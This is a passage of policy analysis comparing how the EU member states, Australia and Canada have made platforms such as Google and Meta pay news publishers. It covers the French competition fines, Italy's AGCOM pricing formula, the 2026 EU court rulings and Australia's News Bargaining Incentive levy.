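The directive also lacks any procedure for agreeing on a price. Furgał and Kretschmer observe that EU legislators left bargaining to the market and the member states, although the purpose of the right was to produce licensing deals. Each country could therefore add its own bargaining rules, and several did. In Mahoney and Thelen's terms this is layering, because the new rules were added to the right without replacing it.

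### Germany and Spain replace their laws

Member states had until 7 June 2021 to write the directive into national law, and Germany's new provisions took effect that day. The 2013 law had been unenforceable because Germany had omitted a required notification, but a law that carries out an EU directive does not need one. VG Media, by then renamed Corint Media, asked Google for €420 million for 2022, and Google offered €3.2 million. Even that offer was about a hundred times what VG Media had earned from the old right in 2017.

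Spain changed its law in November 2021, so publishers there can now negotiate for themselves and, if they like, charge nothing. Google News reopened in Spain in June 2022, seven and a half years after it closed. Spain's competition authority opened proceedings over Google's treatment of publishers in March 2023, after a complaint from the collecting society CEDRO.

Neither country deserves much credit for replacing its law, because both had seen poor results for years and acted only when an EU deadline obliged them to. Publishers also lost little from the change.

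### France fines Google into negotiating

France passed its version first, in July 2019. That September Google announced that it would show extracts and pictures from European publishers in France only if they let it do so for free. Even with the new right, most French publishers agreed for fear of losing readers to rivals, as Axel Springer had in 2014.

AFP and two associations of newspaper and magazine publishers, APIG and SEPM, then complained to the French competition authority that Google was abusing its dominant position. In April 2020 the authority ordered Google to negotiate in good faith while it investigated. It objected, among other things, that Google had imposed the same price of zero on every publisher without considering their individual circumstances. In 2016 a Berlin court had accepted very similar conduct as good for both sides. Google appealed against the French order and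 lost. In July 2021 the authority fined Google €500 million for disobeying the order.

Google proposed commitments in December 2021, and the authority made them binding in June 2022. Furgał and Kretschmer describe how they work:

1. A publisher, a news agency or a collecting society sends Google a request to negotiate.
2. Google must supply the data needed to judge what the content is worth, and must make an offer.
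3. If the two sides have not agreed after three months, the publisher can go to an arbitral tribunal, which sets a minimum price per impression (each time Google displays the content). Google cannot in practice take a publisher there against its will.
4. A trustee, whom Google picks from candidates approved by the authority, watches over all of this. Publishers may ignore the trustee's opinions, but Google must follow them.

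The commitments also keep payment for the right separate from Google News Showcase, a product for which Google pays some publishers to select and present stories. Publishers had complained that Google included the new right in Showcase contracts, so nobody could tell how much it was paying for the right itself.

AFP, APIG and SEPM all signed licences with Google before the commitments became binding, and a collecting society for press publishers signed one in October 2023. In March 2024 the authority fined Google a further €250 million for breaking four of its seven commitments. One breach concerned Bard, Google's chatbot, which the company had trained on publishers' articles without telling them. Google did not contest the facts.

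French publishers owe their contracts to both the publishers' right and competition law. The right gave them something to sell, and the French competition authority stopped Google from setting the price at zero. This method works only against companies that abuse a dominant position, and it requires a determined authority. The fines totalled €750 million and went to the French state, while the sums in the licences are secret.

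### Danish publishers bargain together

Danish publishers acted together to avoid undercutting one another as German publishers had. In July 2021, weeks after Denmark adopted the EU right, they founded a collecting society, DPCMO. By 2023 it had 37 members and said it represented 97% of the country's press publishers.

Denmark then used an older rule of its copyright law, the extended collective licence. If a society represents enough rightholders, the culture ministry can approve its licences so that they also cover similar publishers who never joined, unless they opt out. Aggregators can get one licence for nearly the whole press, and few outlets remain outside it that might offer a lower price. If a platform finds the terms unreasonable, it can ask a public licensing board to review them.

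Furgał and Kretschmer report that DPCMO had reached agreements with Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and several smaller search engines and aggregators by the end of 2023. It began signing them before the ministry approved the scheme that September. Facebook did not sign, and the ministry appointed a mediator. This may be because Meta had less to lose by refusing. A search engine is less useful without a country's newspapers, but people do not visit Facebook mainly for the news. These contracts are also confidential, and DPCMO had not published its rules for dividing the money.

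In May 2022 Google started its own licensing scheme, Extended News Previews. It offers publishers an annual sum for longer extracts, based on how often their sites appear in search results and on the advertising revenue from those results pages. Publishers can send comments, but the offer seems to be final. A publisher that turns it down apparently stays in the search results unpaid unless it leaves Google Search altogether. Google counted more than 1,500 agreements in June 2023, and by October the scheme covered 16 EU countries.

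### How Italy sets the price

Italy gave the job to its communications regulator, AGCOM. A publisher and a platform first have 30 days to agree. While they talk, the platform must hand over the data needed to calculate a price, and it may not reduce the publisher's visibility in search results, a ban aimed at the tactic Google used against Axel Springer. If the talks fail, either side can take its price to AGCOM, which has 60 days to decide which side's price meets its criteria.

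This resembles the final-offer arbitration in Australia's bargaining code, but AGCOM may reject both offers and set the sum itself. That removes much of the pressure to make a reasonable offer, since a publisher that asks for far too much can still expect roughly the fair price. The newspaper group GEDI, which owns *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, asked Meta for €30 million, and Meta offered less than €40,000, according to *AgCom* in the newsletter matricedigitale. GEDI's figure included Instagram, but that cannot explain why it was more than 750 times Meta's.

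AGCOM's *Delibera n. 180/25/CONS* (2025) sets out how the regulator calculated GEDI's payment for Facebook. AGCOM started with Facebook's 2022 advertising revenue in Italy and took the part that corresponds to the time users spend on news. It reduced this to the part that comes from publishers' posts, and then to GEDI's share of those posts. It then subtracted what GEDI earned from readers Facebook sent to GEDI's sites. GEDI receives up to 70% of the remainder.

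In the earlier example, showing news brings in 100 of extra advertising revenue, 80 for the platform and 20 for the publisher. The formula subtracts the publisher's 20 from the platform's 80, which leaves a base of 60. At 62%, the rate AGCOM chose for GEDI, the platform pays the publisher 37.2, so the platform ends up with 42.8 and the publisher with 57.2. Subtracting the publisher's 20 takes account of the critics' point that traffic is worth something to publishers. If each earned 50, the platform would owe nothing.

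AGCOM built up the 62% from seven criteria:

| Criterion | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Audience of GEDI's pages on Facebook | 20 |
| GEDI's online audience in general | 17 |
| Number of journalists | 14 |
| Growth in GEDI's spending on technology | 5 |
| Meta's spending on technology for news (would lower the rate) | 0 |
| Codes of conduct (6 for GEDI, less 3 for Meta) | 3 |
| Age of GEDI's oldest newspaper, founded in 1664 | 3 |

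Most of these points favor large publishers. If a small, new site's articles earned Facebook as much as a large, old newspaper's, the site would still receive a lower percentage. One defense is that large newsrooms cost more and do more of the original reporting. But a newspaper's age does not affect what an article is worth to Facebook, and such criteria make the payment look partly like a subsidy to established publishers.

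The procedure was also slow. GEDI applied in September 2023 and AGCOM decided 22 months later, in July 2025. In December 2023 the administrative court for Lazio, the region around Rome, suspended the regulation at Meta's request and sent questions to the EU court. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, restored the regulation in March 2024. The Italian courts then struck down AGCOM's first request for data, and Meta also challenged the second in court. AGCOM instead used figures from audience-measurement firms for much of the calculation. It rejected both sides' offers and set its own sum, which it blacked out in the published text.

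Meta does not have to sign a contract even at that sum. If the two sides still cannot agree, either can take the dispute to an ordinary court.

### The judgment of 12 May 2026

Meta argued that Italy had gone beyond Article 15 and had infringed the freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Member States may make provision for publishers of press publications* (2026), held that a system like the Italian one is permissible on three conditions:

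- The payment must be the price of a permission that the publisher gives.
- Publishers must remain able to refuse permission or to give it for free.
- A platform that does not use a publisher's publications owes nothing.

The EU Court of Justice left the Italian court to check whether Italian law meets its conditions. The EU judges accepted the duties to negotiate, share data and keep publishers visible during the talks. They reasoned that publishers are in a weaker position because only the platforms know how much they earn from using news. A platform that hides a publisher during negotiations can also put pressure on it and conceal what its articles are worth. The duties restrict Meta's freedom, but the judges thought this was justified because the duties help publishers recover their investment and support a free and varied press.

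Commentators on the judgment disagree about who won. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Meta v. AGCOM* calls it an important endorsement of the Italian model. The copyright scholar Rosati (2026) argues in *Italian transposition of press publishers' right may be compatible with EU law* that the ruling is not simply a victory for the media over large technology companies, and stresses that the judges forbid member states to replace the exclusive right with "a mere right to compensation". The judges also said that a platform that neither uses nor intends to use a publication has no duty to pay for it, share data or preserve its visibility.

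I think both readings are partly right. The judgment protects regulators that help set a price, but it also leaves platforms free to stop showing press publications if they are unwilling to pay.

The Lazio court in Rome rejected Meta's challenge in October 2026. Andrea Riffeser Monti, president of the Italian newspaper publishers' federation FIEG, said the ruling confirmed that the regulation was fully lawful, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Editoria*. Meta could still appeal to the Council of State.

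Whether Facebook is legally using the articles that publishers post there could matter more to the sums than the principle does. Publishers themselves post much of the news on Facebook, and AGCOM based GEDI's payment entirely on such posts. It assumed that ordinary users' posts contained only bare links, which are free, and reasoned that Meta reuses a publisher's post whenever its software places it in people's feeds. If judges decided that Facebook merely hosts what publishers post, little of that payment would be left. Rosati expects lawsuits in several countries over whether a platform "uses" the articles that its users upload.

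### Belgium and the freedom to walk away

Belgium's law of 19 June 2022 also provides for supervised negotiation, with the country's telecommunications regulator in a role like AGCOM's. Subsidiaries of Google and Meta challenged the law in the Constitutional Court. So did Spotify, the streaming service Streamz and several record companies, which object to a separate part of the law on payments to authors and performers. The Constitutional Court referred questions to the EU court.

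The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), summarises the opinion that Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court's judges, gave on 19 November 2026. Szpunar thinks a member state may put an authority in charge of the negotiations and make platforms supply data, provided that publishers need the data and keep it confidential. Relying on the May judgment, he adds that publishers must be able to refuse a licence or grant one for free, and that both sides must remain free not to sign a contract.

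Szpunar also thinks the right does not apply when publishers themselves put their publications on a service, but does apply when a service reuses something the publisher has already put online, because that is a new and separate act. AGCOM would say that Facebook's feed is reuse, while Meta would say that the publisher put the article there. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

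Under these limits, a member state that passed Spain's 2014 law today, with its compulsory payment, as its version of Article 15 would break EU law. EU law has therefore removed an option from national legislators, which is the first sign of lock-in described earlier. Those who want to stop publishers from undercutting one another can now do so only indirectly, for example with joint bargaining as in Denmark or a rule against demoting publishers as in Italy. A member state disappointed with the results also cannot drop the right, since only EU legislators can repeal Article 15. The judgment concerns laws that implement Article 15, so it does not settle whether a country may tax platforms and spend the money on journalism.

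### What publishers and journalists have received

The clearest published figures come from Italy. In July 2024, in its first decision against a platform rather than a press-monitoring firm, AGCOM (2024) set what Microsoft owed GEDI for using its articles on the search engine Bing. 9colonne, an Italian news agency, puts the sum at €335,330 for 2021 and €393,510 for 2022. That is modest for one of Italy's largest newspaper groups, but Bing is a small search engine. If a rival earned 20 times as much from GEDI's articles, and GEDI earned 20 times as much from the traffic the rival sent it, the same formula at the same rate would give nearly €8 million a year. GEDI said it would use the decision to open talks with other platforms.

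Few publishers have followed. *Fair remuneration for online publishing*, by the Italian law firm GMDE, counts just over 20 applications to AGCOM since the regulation took effect and names four awards, two of them against the platforms Microsoft and Meta. AGCOM decided a claim by GEDI against LinkedIn in December 2025.

Journalists have gained less. Only a handful of member states fixed the "appropriate share" that authors should get. Furgał collected the figures, and Techdirt's *The Copyright Directive's Link Tax Has Been A Failure* reproduces them:

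| Country | Authors' share of the publisher's income from the right |
|---|---|
| Italy | 2–5% |
| Greece | 15% or 25%, depending on how many of the publisher's journalists are salaried |
| Bulgaria | At least 20% |
| Germany | At least a third |
| Lithuania | 50% |

Furgał doubts that the work of producing news differs this much between countries, and sees no sign that the share makes a substantial difference to journalists' incomes. The Bing award shows why. Five per cent of the two years' payment is about €36,400, and AGCOM places GEDI among publishers with more than 100 journalists, so each journalist would receive less than €365 for the two years together. Even Lithuania's 50% would come to less than €3,650 each. Techdirt, a long-standing critic of such laws, takes the low sums as proof that the promise to journalists was a ploy to win votes in the Parliament. The sums could equally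 be low because publishers themselves had collected so little by then.

Critics of the right often say that it pays little without a regulator behind it, and the French case supports them. French publishers held the new right but gave Google free licences until the competition authority intervened. Google's own licensing scheme is a weak counterexample. No regulator ordered it, but Google launched it ten months after the €500 million fine, which probably played a part. Denmark is a better one. Its publishers bargained as a block and signed up Google and Microsoft without any authority setting a price, though they had less success with Meta.

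It is harder to tell whether the payments are substantial, because nearly all the contracts are secret. Supporters can point to well over a thousand licences where there used to be almost none. Critics can reply that a company with Google's revenues would sign many small contracts to avoid a few large ones. Publishers in Italy, which has the most detailed rules, did not sound as though they had been paid. After the Lazio court's ruling in October 2026, Riffeser Monti said he hoped the right would now take full effect.

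## Australia moves from a bargaining code to a levy, 2017 to 2026

The European Union gave publishers a property right and left each country to work out how to set the price. Australia's 2021 bargaining code instead regulated negotiations between publishers and platforms, without creating a new right. Australian publishers soon had contracts reportedly worth A$250 million a year, but Meta then stopped paying. In August 2026 Parliament added a levy that platforms can reduce by signing deals with publishers.

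### A bargaining problem

In December 2017 the Australian government asked the competition regulator, the ACCC, to study how search engines and social networks were affecting the news business. In July 2019 the ACCC found that Google and Facebook were unavoidable trading partners, because a newspaper that left Google would lose many of its readers, while Google would lose one newspaper among hundreds. This imbalance can push the price of news towards zero even if the platform breaks no law. French publishers had to persuade a regulator that Google was probably abusing its dominance, but the ACCC's reasoning did not depend on such a finding.

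Google and the publishers disagreed about how much news was worth to the platforms. In 2020 Google put its yearly revenue from advertisements beside news searches in Australia at about A$10 million. Peter Costello, chairman of Nine, which owns television stations and newspapers, wanted Google and Facebook to pay A$600 million a year. Michael Miller, who runs News Corp's Australian business, suggested up to A$1 billion. Google's figure excluded any value news had in bringing people back for other searches. Costello's figure was a tenth of the two companies' estimated Australian advertising revenue, and he did not base that share on how much news their users read.

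The government first asked the companies to agree on voluntary codes, but in April 2020 it told the ACCC to write a compulsory one instead.

### How the 2021 code works

The code became law in early 2021 and is still in force. It sets out these steps:

1. The treasurer designates a platform, after considering whether it has a large bargaining advantage over Australian news businesses. The duties below apply only to designated platforms.
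2. News businesses register with the media regulator, ACMA. They need annual revenue above A$150,000 and must meet tests of content, Australian audience and professional standards.
3. A registered business asks the platform to bargain, and both must negotiate in good faith.
4. If talks and then mediation fail, a panel decides by final-offer arbitration.

The panel weighs what the news is worth to the platform, what the platform's traffic is worth to the publisher, what the news costs to produce and whether the payment would unduly burden the platform. It can change an offer only if both offers would seriously harm the public interest. In Italy, the regulator may always set its own sum. A platform that breaks the Australian rules risks a fine of up to 10% of its Australian turnover.

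No panel has ever chosen between two offers, because no treasurer has designated a platform. Final-offer arbitration mattered only as a threat, but a serious one. If the offers had been as far apart as the public figures above, 600 against 10, a panel would have had to award 600 if it thought 310 was fair, but 10 if it thought 300 was fair. Google asked for ordinary arbitration based on comparable deals, which would have favoured it because most existing deals had a price of zero.

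### Facebook's block, February 2021

In January 2021 Google told a Senate committee that it might withdraw its search engine from Australia. Instead it signed contracts, and by 17 February it had agreed terms with News Corp and with Seven West Media, a television and newspaper group.

On 18 February Facebook instead stopped Australians from seeing or posting any news, and everyone else from seeing or posting Australian news. It argued that publishers chose to put their articles on Facebook, that news made up less than 4% of what users saw, and that it had sent Australian publishers about 5.1 billion free clicks in 2020, which it valued at A$407 million. The block also removed the pages of health departments, fire services, charities and the weather bureau, days before Australia began vaccinating people against Covid-19. Facebook blamed the bill's broad definition of news. In 2022 whistleblowers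 alleged that the company had blocked those pages to gain leverage, which it denied.

The government and Facebook reached a settlement on 23 February, and Parliament passed the amended code two days later. The amendments had four main effects:

- Before designating a platform, the treasurer must consider whether it has already contributed to Australian news through commercial deals.
- The treasurer must give a platform a month's notice of designation.
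- The parties must try mediation before arbitration.
- A platform does not break the rule against discrimination merely by paying publishers different amounts under commercial deals.

The first amendment changed the code most. It let a platform avoid arbitration by signing enough contracts, and the treasurer would judge how many were enough. Platforms could therefore still largely choose whom to pay.

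### Deals without designation

The code produced around 36 agreements, one of them covering 24 smaller publishers, according to Derek Wilding's account for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). The opposition senator Sarah Henderson (2026), in *News Media Bargaining (Administration) Bill 2026, second reading debate*, put their reported value at A$250 million a year and credited Google with about 70% of them. Press estimates of Meta's share were about A$70 million a year. The contracts are secret, so none of these sums is certain. Henderson's party, which passed the code in coalition with the Nationals, has an interest in a high figure.

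News Corp, Nine, Seven, the public broadcaster ABC and Guardian Australia all signed deals with Google, and some also signed with Facebook. Google also signed with SBS, the multicultural public broadcaster, and The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics, but Facebook refused to deal with either. Neither outlet could take Facebook to arbitration, because only the treasurer could open that route and the treasurer was satisfied with Facebook's deals with other publishers.

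Even A$250 million would be much less than Costello's A$600 million, though it would be 25 times Google's estimate for its own service. Supporters can argue that the threat of arbitration raised payments well above the zero that market power had imposed, while critics can argue that the platforms paid to avoid conflict with the government and chose publishers with political influence. The refusal to pay SBS and The Conversation fits the critics' account better, since both produce the kind of journalism the code was meant to support.

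The payments also gave publishers something to lose. The ABC used the money to employ journalists in regional Australia. Coate and Morris expect this kind of investment to make a beneficiary fight harder for a policy.

### A platform without news owes nothing

The code tied payment to carrying news, so a platform could avoid paying by removing news. Suppose news adds 30 a year to a platform's profit and the arbitrators would make it pay 70. The platform would do better to remove news and lose the 30. No payment above 30 would last, however sound the arbitrators' reasoning.

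The figure is probably lower for Facebook, whose users come mainly for other things, than for Google. Australian legislators had seen this weakness during Facebook's week without news, before they voted, whereas the German legislators of 2013 perhaps did not know of it. It would still be harsh to call the code an avoidable error in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense, because Meta signed contracts anyway and paid for about three years.

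By 2024 Meta valued news less. In August 2023 it had removed news in Canada rather than pay under a law that copied the Australian code. On 1 March 2024 it announced that it would not renew its Australian contracts and would close Facebook News, a separate section for articles, in April. Meta said that use of the section in Australia and the United States had fallen by more than 80% in a year, and that news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their feeds worldwide.

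Meta let its contracts with publishers run out. Henderson told the Senate that Meta had broken the law, but this is wrong, or at least unproven, because the duty to bargain applies only to designated platforms and Meta was never designated. Publishers soon felt the loss. In June 2024, Nine announced that it would cut up to 200 jobs and named the end of Meta's payments as one of several reasons.

### What the government could do about Meta

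The treasurer could have designated Meta at once, which would have required it to bargain, but Meta could then have removed news and owed nothing. Treasury (2025), the finance ministry's consultation paper on replacing the code, acknowledged that the code offers no recourse in that case.

According to Henderson, Rod Sims, who had led the ACCC when it wrote the code, favoured a deeming provision. The law would treat a platform as carrying news whether or not it did, so that Meta could not escape arbitration. This would have kept the existing arbitration system, but an arbitrator would have had to price the use of articles the platform was not using. A rule forcing platforms to carry news would have avoided that problem, but it would have required the state to decide what a private company must publish, and how prominently.

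The Centre for Media Transition at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) wanted a tax on platforms, with the proceeds shared among news outlets and no role for deals. Julie Eisenberg, writing for UTS (2026), suspects that objections from the US government helped steer ministers towards a scheme tied to the existing code instead. Under that scheme, the government hopes platforms will make deals with publishers rather than pay the tax, which makes it easier to present abroad as an encouragement to do business.

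In December 2024 the government announced a levy with offsets. It did not release draft legislation until April 2026, and in June ministers put off introducing it until after the winter recess (AdNews, *Publishers are ‘disappointed’ in the government over the NBI delay*, 2026). SBS told the trade magazine AdNews that the need for the legislation was critical because agreements under the code were expiring. Parliament passed the levy, called the News Bargaining Incentive, on 20 August 2026.

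### Who pays, and how much

The levy applies to corporate groups that meet two tests, according to KPMG's *Australia* (2026). The group must run a social network with more than 5 million monthly users in Australia or a search engine with more than 10 million. It must also earn more than A$250 million a year from Australian digital advertising on those services. The levy covers Meta, Google, TikTok and Microsoft's LinkedIn, according to *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (Stan, 2026).

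The rate is 2.75%. Several reports published on the day of the vote gave 2.5%, the rate in the bill as the government introduced it. The company applies the rate to its advertising revenue two years earlier, so the charge for 2026–27 depends on revenue in 2024–25. It can then subtract what it pays to registered news businesses, at a favourable rate:

- Each dollar paid to a large news group cancels A$1.50 of the levy.
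- Each dollar paid to a group with turnover below about A$50 million cancels A$2.
- The platform gets no reduction at all unless it has new spending with at least eight separate news groups.
- No single group can account for more than a quarter of the levy.

The levy on a platform with A$2 billion of relevant revenue is 2.75%, or A$55 million. The platform can cancel it by spending A$36.7 million (55 / 1.5) on deals with large publishers or A$27.5 million (55 / 2) on deals with small ones.

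| What the platform does (A$ million) | Pays publishers | Pays levy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs no deals | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| Signs eight or more deals, all with large groups | 36.7 | 0 | 36.7 |
| Signs eight or more deals, all with small groups | 27.5 | 0 | 27.5 |
| Signs two large deals at the cap and six small ones | 32.1 | 0 | 32.1 |
| Signs seven large deals and no eighth | 36.7 | 55 | 91.7 |

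Tax widens the gap between the cost of the levy and the cost of deals. Platforms cannot deduct the levy for company tax purposes, according to the Australian Taxation Office's guidance, *News bargaining incentive*, but they can deduct deals as an ordinary business expense. For a platform that pays Australia's 30% company tax on its local profits, A$36.7 million of deals costs A$25.7 million after tax, less than half of the A$55 million levy.

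The cap limits each group to A$13.75 million of the A$55 million. A contract of A$9.2 million with a large publisher reaches the cap, as does one of A$6.9 million with a small publisher. The platform can carry any excess forward to later years if it has its eight deals.

Four large contracts at the cap would thus cancel the whole levy, and the other four deals could be tiny. The platform loses the entire reduction without an eighth publisher, but it can probably find one cheaply because dozens of small outlets could fill the place.

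### Lobbying over the rate and the cap

The scheme's main numbers changed repeatedly in the last three weeks before the vote.

| | April draft | Plan of 3 August | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 2.25% | 2.5% | 2.75% |
| Revenue it applies to | All Australian revenue | Digital advertising | Digital advertising |
| Deals needed | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Most of the levy one deal can cancel | 25% | About 17% | 25% |
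| Value of A$1 paid to a small publisher | A$1.70 | A$2 | A$2 |
| Professional networks such as LinkedIn | Exempt | Covered | Covered |

News Corp and Nine objected to the plan of 3 August because more deals and a lower cap would have meant less money for each of them. AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026) reports that the government restored the 25% cap after they argued that the change undervalued the largest employers of journalists. On A$2 billion of revenue, the plan of 3 August would have let a platform offset at most A$5.6 million paid to one large publisher. The Act allows A$9.2 million, which is 65% more. The big groups won that increase in 17 days. Country Press Australia, which represents about 240 local and regional papers, welcomed the move to eight deals.

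The opposition pressed for the higher rate of 2.75%. Ministers expected the 2.5% version to yield deals worth A$200–250 million a year. Henderson objected that publishers had been getting at least A$250 million in 2021 and would be worse off under the new scheme. At 2.75%, the same estimate becomes A$220–275 million. Both sides thus treated the code's payments as the minimum for its successor, regardless of how the value of news to the platforms had changed since.

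Narrowing the revenue base helped Google and Microsoft more than Meta, because they sell cloud services and subscriptions, which the April draft would have covered. Google's bill is lower under the Act than under that draft if advertising is less than about 82% of its Australian revenue. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so its bill rises by about 22%.

### Sharing out the levy money

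The government passes all of the levy on to news outlets through a second scheme, the News Journalism Payments scheme. The scheme first sets aside a tenth, half for Australian Associated Press (AAP), a newswire that supplies other outlets, and half for grants to publishers with revenue under A$150,000. Registered businesses share the rest according to how many editorial staff they employ. Staff at small, regional or "diverse communities" outlets count as 1.2 each. Presenters and opinion writers do not count.

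The 25% cap in the Act limits only how much of a platform's levy one deal can cancel, though AdNews described it as a limit on the share of the levy that one outlet could receive. The sharing formula has no ceiling for a single outlet, according to the law firm JWS's summary, *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026), so a company that employed 40% of the eligible staff could claim about 40% of the money.

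Publishers would collectively receive more money if no platform signed a deal. ChannelNews' *Australia passes new law to make tech giants pay for news* reports government estimates that publishers would receive A$200–250 million a year from deals, but A$350–400 million if the platforms paid the levy instead. Yet each publisher has good reason to sign. Suppose a large publisher employs a quarter of all eligible staff and is negotiating with the A$2 billion platform, which already has its other deals. A contract at the cap would bring the publisher A$9.2 million and remove A$13.75 million from the levy fund. The publisher would have received about A$3.1 million of that money, so it would gain A$6.1 million from signing, while other publishers would lose A$10.7 million. German publishers who gave Google free licences in 2014 faced the same kind of choice.

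Outlets that sign deals can still claim from the fund. LINA, an association of independent local publishers, had asked the government to bar outlets from claiming money collected from platforms they had deals with. LINA warned in its submission, *News Bargaining Incentive revenue distribution* (2026), that the draft formula risked "embedding media concentration". Parliament rejected a proposal by Greens and independents to give small publishers a larger share.

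The researchers Allen and Berg told the government that paying by headcount "locks in decline", because it rewards the number of journalists rather than the journalism they produce. A newsroom that finds a way to do the same reporting with fewer people receives less money. Supporters can fairly reply that nobody has a neutral measure of good journalism, and that a formula based on clicks would reward worse things than employing reporters. But recipients must also keep up their staff numbers for the following year, which ties newsrooms to the payments. A company that has kept staff on because of the fund will face redundancies if the fund runs out of money.

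### Objections from the platforms and the United States

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that represents Meta and Google, calls the levy discriminatory in *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026). Its strongest argument is that the charge has no real connection to whether a platform benefits from news, so a platform that bans every news article pays the same as one that carries many. Under the 2026 judgment on the Italian rules, an EU country could not impose such a charge as part of the publishers' right, because a platform owes nothing for publications it does not use.

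Meta's global figure is that news makes up 3% of what people see, though publishers would dispute this. If news also earns 3% of advertising revenue, a levy of 2.75% would take about 92% of what news brings in, and deals with large publishers would take 61%. The Italian regulator awarded the newspaper group GEDI 62%, but only after subtracting the value of Facebook's traffic to GEDI. On Meta's figure, even the cheaper option of making deals is therefore at the high end of what a regulator has thought fair. The levy may be much closer to an ordinary price for Google, which answers many searches about the news.

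The US objections concern trade. The White House called the draft "foreign extortion", according to AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (2026). In Treasury Ministers' *Interview with Patricia Karvelas, Afternoon Briefing, ABC* (2026), the day after the vote, the interviewer told Daniel Mulino, the assistant treasurer, that a Republican-linked group wanted an investigation under Section 301, the part of US trade law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. Mulino replied that the levy applies to companies from any country, including the Chinese-founded TikTok, and that the government would rather see deals than collect the levy.

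CCIA argues on legal grounds that the levy falls disproportionately on American companies for the benefit of Australian ones. It also cites a clause of the Australia–United States free trade agreement that forbids a government to make an advantage conditional on domestic content. Mulino's answer partly meets the first argument, because TikTok pays too. It doesn't meet the second, because the reduction explicitly depends, by design, on spending money with Australian news businesses.

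### The first deadlines

When Eisenberg wrote in late August, publishers still did not know whether the platforms would sign deals, pay the charge or do some of both. The companies have little reason to decide early, because a deal counts for a given year if the platform finalises it before its reporting period ends. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, report by calendar year, so contracts they sign as late as 31 December 2026 can reduce their charge for 2026. The first tax returns are due at about the same time, six months after the end of the 2025–26 financial year.

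That first charge covers calendar 2025 for both companies, which ended almost eight months before Parliament voted. Google had kept most of its contracts, though Henderson complained that it had let them wither. Transitional rules let Google count a wider range of deals, including some advertising. Meta had ended its contracts in 2024 and could not sign new ones retroactively, so it probably owes most of its first bill. Eisenberg therefore expects the fund to have significant money in its first year but considers later years uncertain.

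### AI companies stay outside

The levy does not apply to companies whose main product is a chatbot. The Act's definition of a search service excludes services that rely solely or primarily on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, but includes search engines that use one to summarise their results. Google therefore pays the levy on advertising around its AI summaries, while OpenAI pays nothing. The exclusion is less clear for chatbots that search the web before answering. KPMG describes it as covering services that answer without an underlying search, which is narrower than the wording JWS gives.

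The government promised a separate response on AI, which Wilding thought could have been part of the same package. Leaving AI out is a problem even if AI companies owe publishers nothing. If people move from search engines to chatbots, the advertising revenue covered by the levy will shrink, and so will the payments, without legislators voting to cut them. That would be drift in Mahoney and Thelen's sense. Google could also argue that a search engine built mostly around a language model no longer meets the definition.

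### Correction or deeper commitment

Parliament introduced the levy to correct a flaw that Meta's exit had exposed. A platform no longer saves anything by removing news, so doing so would now leave it 30 worse off. Parliament can also undo the levy more easily than an EU country can leave Article 15, because the levy gave publishers no property right and an ordinary Act could cut the rate or abolish the charge. The law requires an independent review, though JWS and KPMG mention no end date for the levy.

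In other respects the commitment has grown. The old code remains, and its register determines who can receive money under the new scheme. The opposition measured the levy against the A$250 million that publishers reportedly received in 2021. Labor inherited the code from its opponents but now has its own scheme, and because both major parties voted for it, neither can easily campaign against it.

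News Corp and Nine were influential long before 2021 and might have won a levy without the code, but their influence alone does not explain the form of the law. A government starting afresh and wanting to fund journalism could have taxed platforms and shared out the proceeds, as the Centre for Media Transition proposed. But the code had made private contracts the normal way to fund news, so ministers designed a tax whose best outcome, in Mulino's account, is that nobody pays it.

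Large publishers can gain from either deals with the platforms or the levy's fund. AAP and the smallest outlets are guaranteed a share only of the fund, so they get more when the platforms refuse to sign deals. Any future government that makes deals more attractive will therefore reduce their funding.

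## Canada enacts a payment law and backs away from it, 2022 to 2026

Canada introduced a bargaining law in 2022, a year after Australia passed its code. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Canada's News Bargaining Code* (2025), the government was already subsidising journalism through a C$595 million package from 2019, but layoffs and closures had continued, and the Australian code looked like a way to get more money from platforms instead of the government. Parliament passed the Online News Act in June 2023. Meta then removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada, and Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year in return for an exemption. In 2026 the government reportedly came close to exempting Meta as well, and its November budget gave newsrooms more public money.

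### A fixed test in place of a minister's choice

Canada's Online News Act uses a fixed test to determine which platforms it covers, whereas Australia's law lets the treasurer designate them. According to the *Status Report on the Implementation of the Online News Act 2024-2025* (2025) from the CRTC, Canada's communications regulator, the Act applies to companies with yearly revenue of at least C$1 billion that run a search engine with at least 20 million monthly visitors in Canada, about half the population, or a social network with at least 20 million monthly users there. Companies decide for themselves whether they qualify, and those that do must notify the CRTC within 180 days.

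| | Australia, 2021 | Canada, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a platform under the law | The treasurer's decision | Its size |
| How it can escape arbitration | By signing enough deals to satisfy the treasurer | By signing deals that meet written criteria, for which the CRTC grants an exemption |
| Who sets the price if talks fail | A panel that chooses one of two offers | A panel that chooses one of two offers |
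| What a platform without news owes | Nothing | Nothing |

Any eligible news business, alone or in a group, can require a platform to bargain. The two sides have 90 days to negotiate and 120 days for mediation, and the panel then has 45 days to choose an offer. A Canadian dispute would last about eight and a half months, compared with the 22 months the Italian regulator spent on GEDI's claim against Meta.

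A news business can qualify under the payment law by holding the status that gives access to Canada's tax credit for journalists' salaries. The law thus took this category from the subsidy it was meant to supplement.

Facebook ended its news block in Australia within a week, but only after winning an amendment that let platforms avoid designation by signing deals. Because it had relented so quickly, Canadian legislators could reasonably have taken the threat of another block for a bluff. Canada offered a similar exemption on stricter terms, since a platform had to satisfy a regulator after a public consultation. Canada had also strengthened the threat of arbitration, and a platform that kept showing news would face claims from hundreds of businesses for an amount it could not predict. It would owe nothing if it dropped news.

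### Meta removes news

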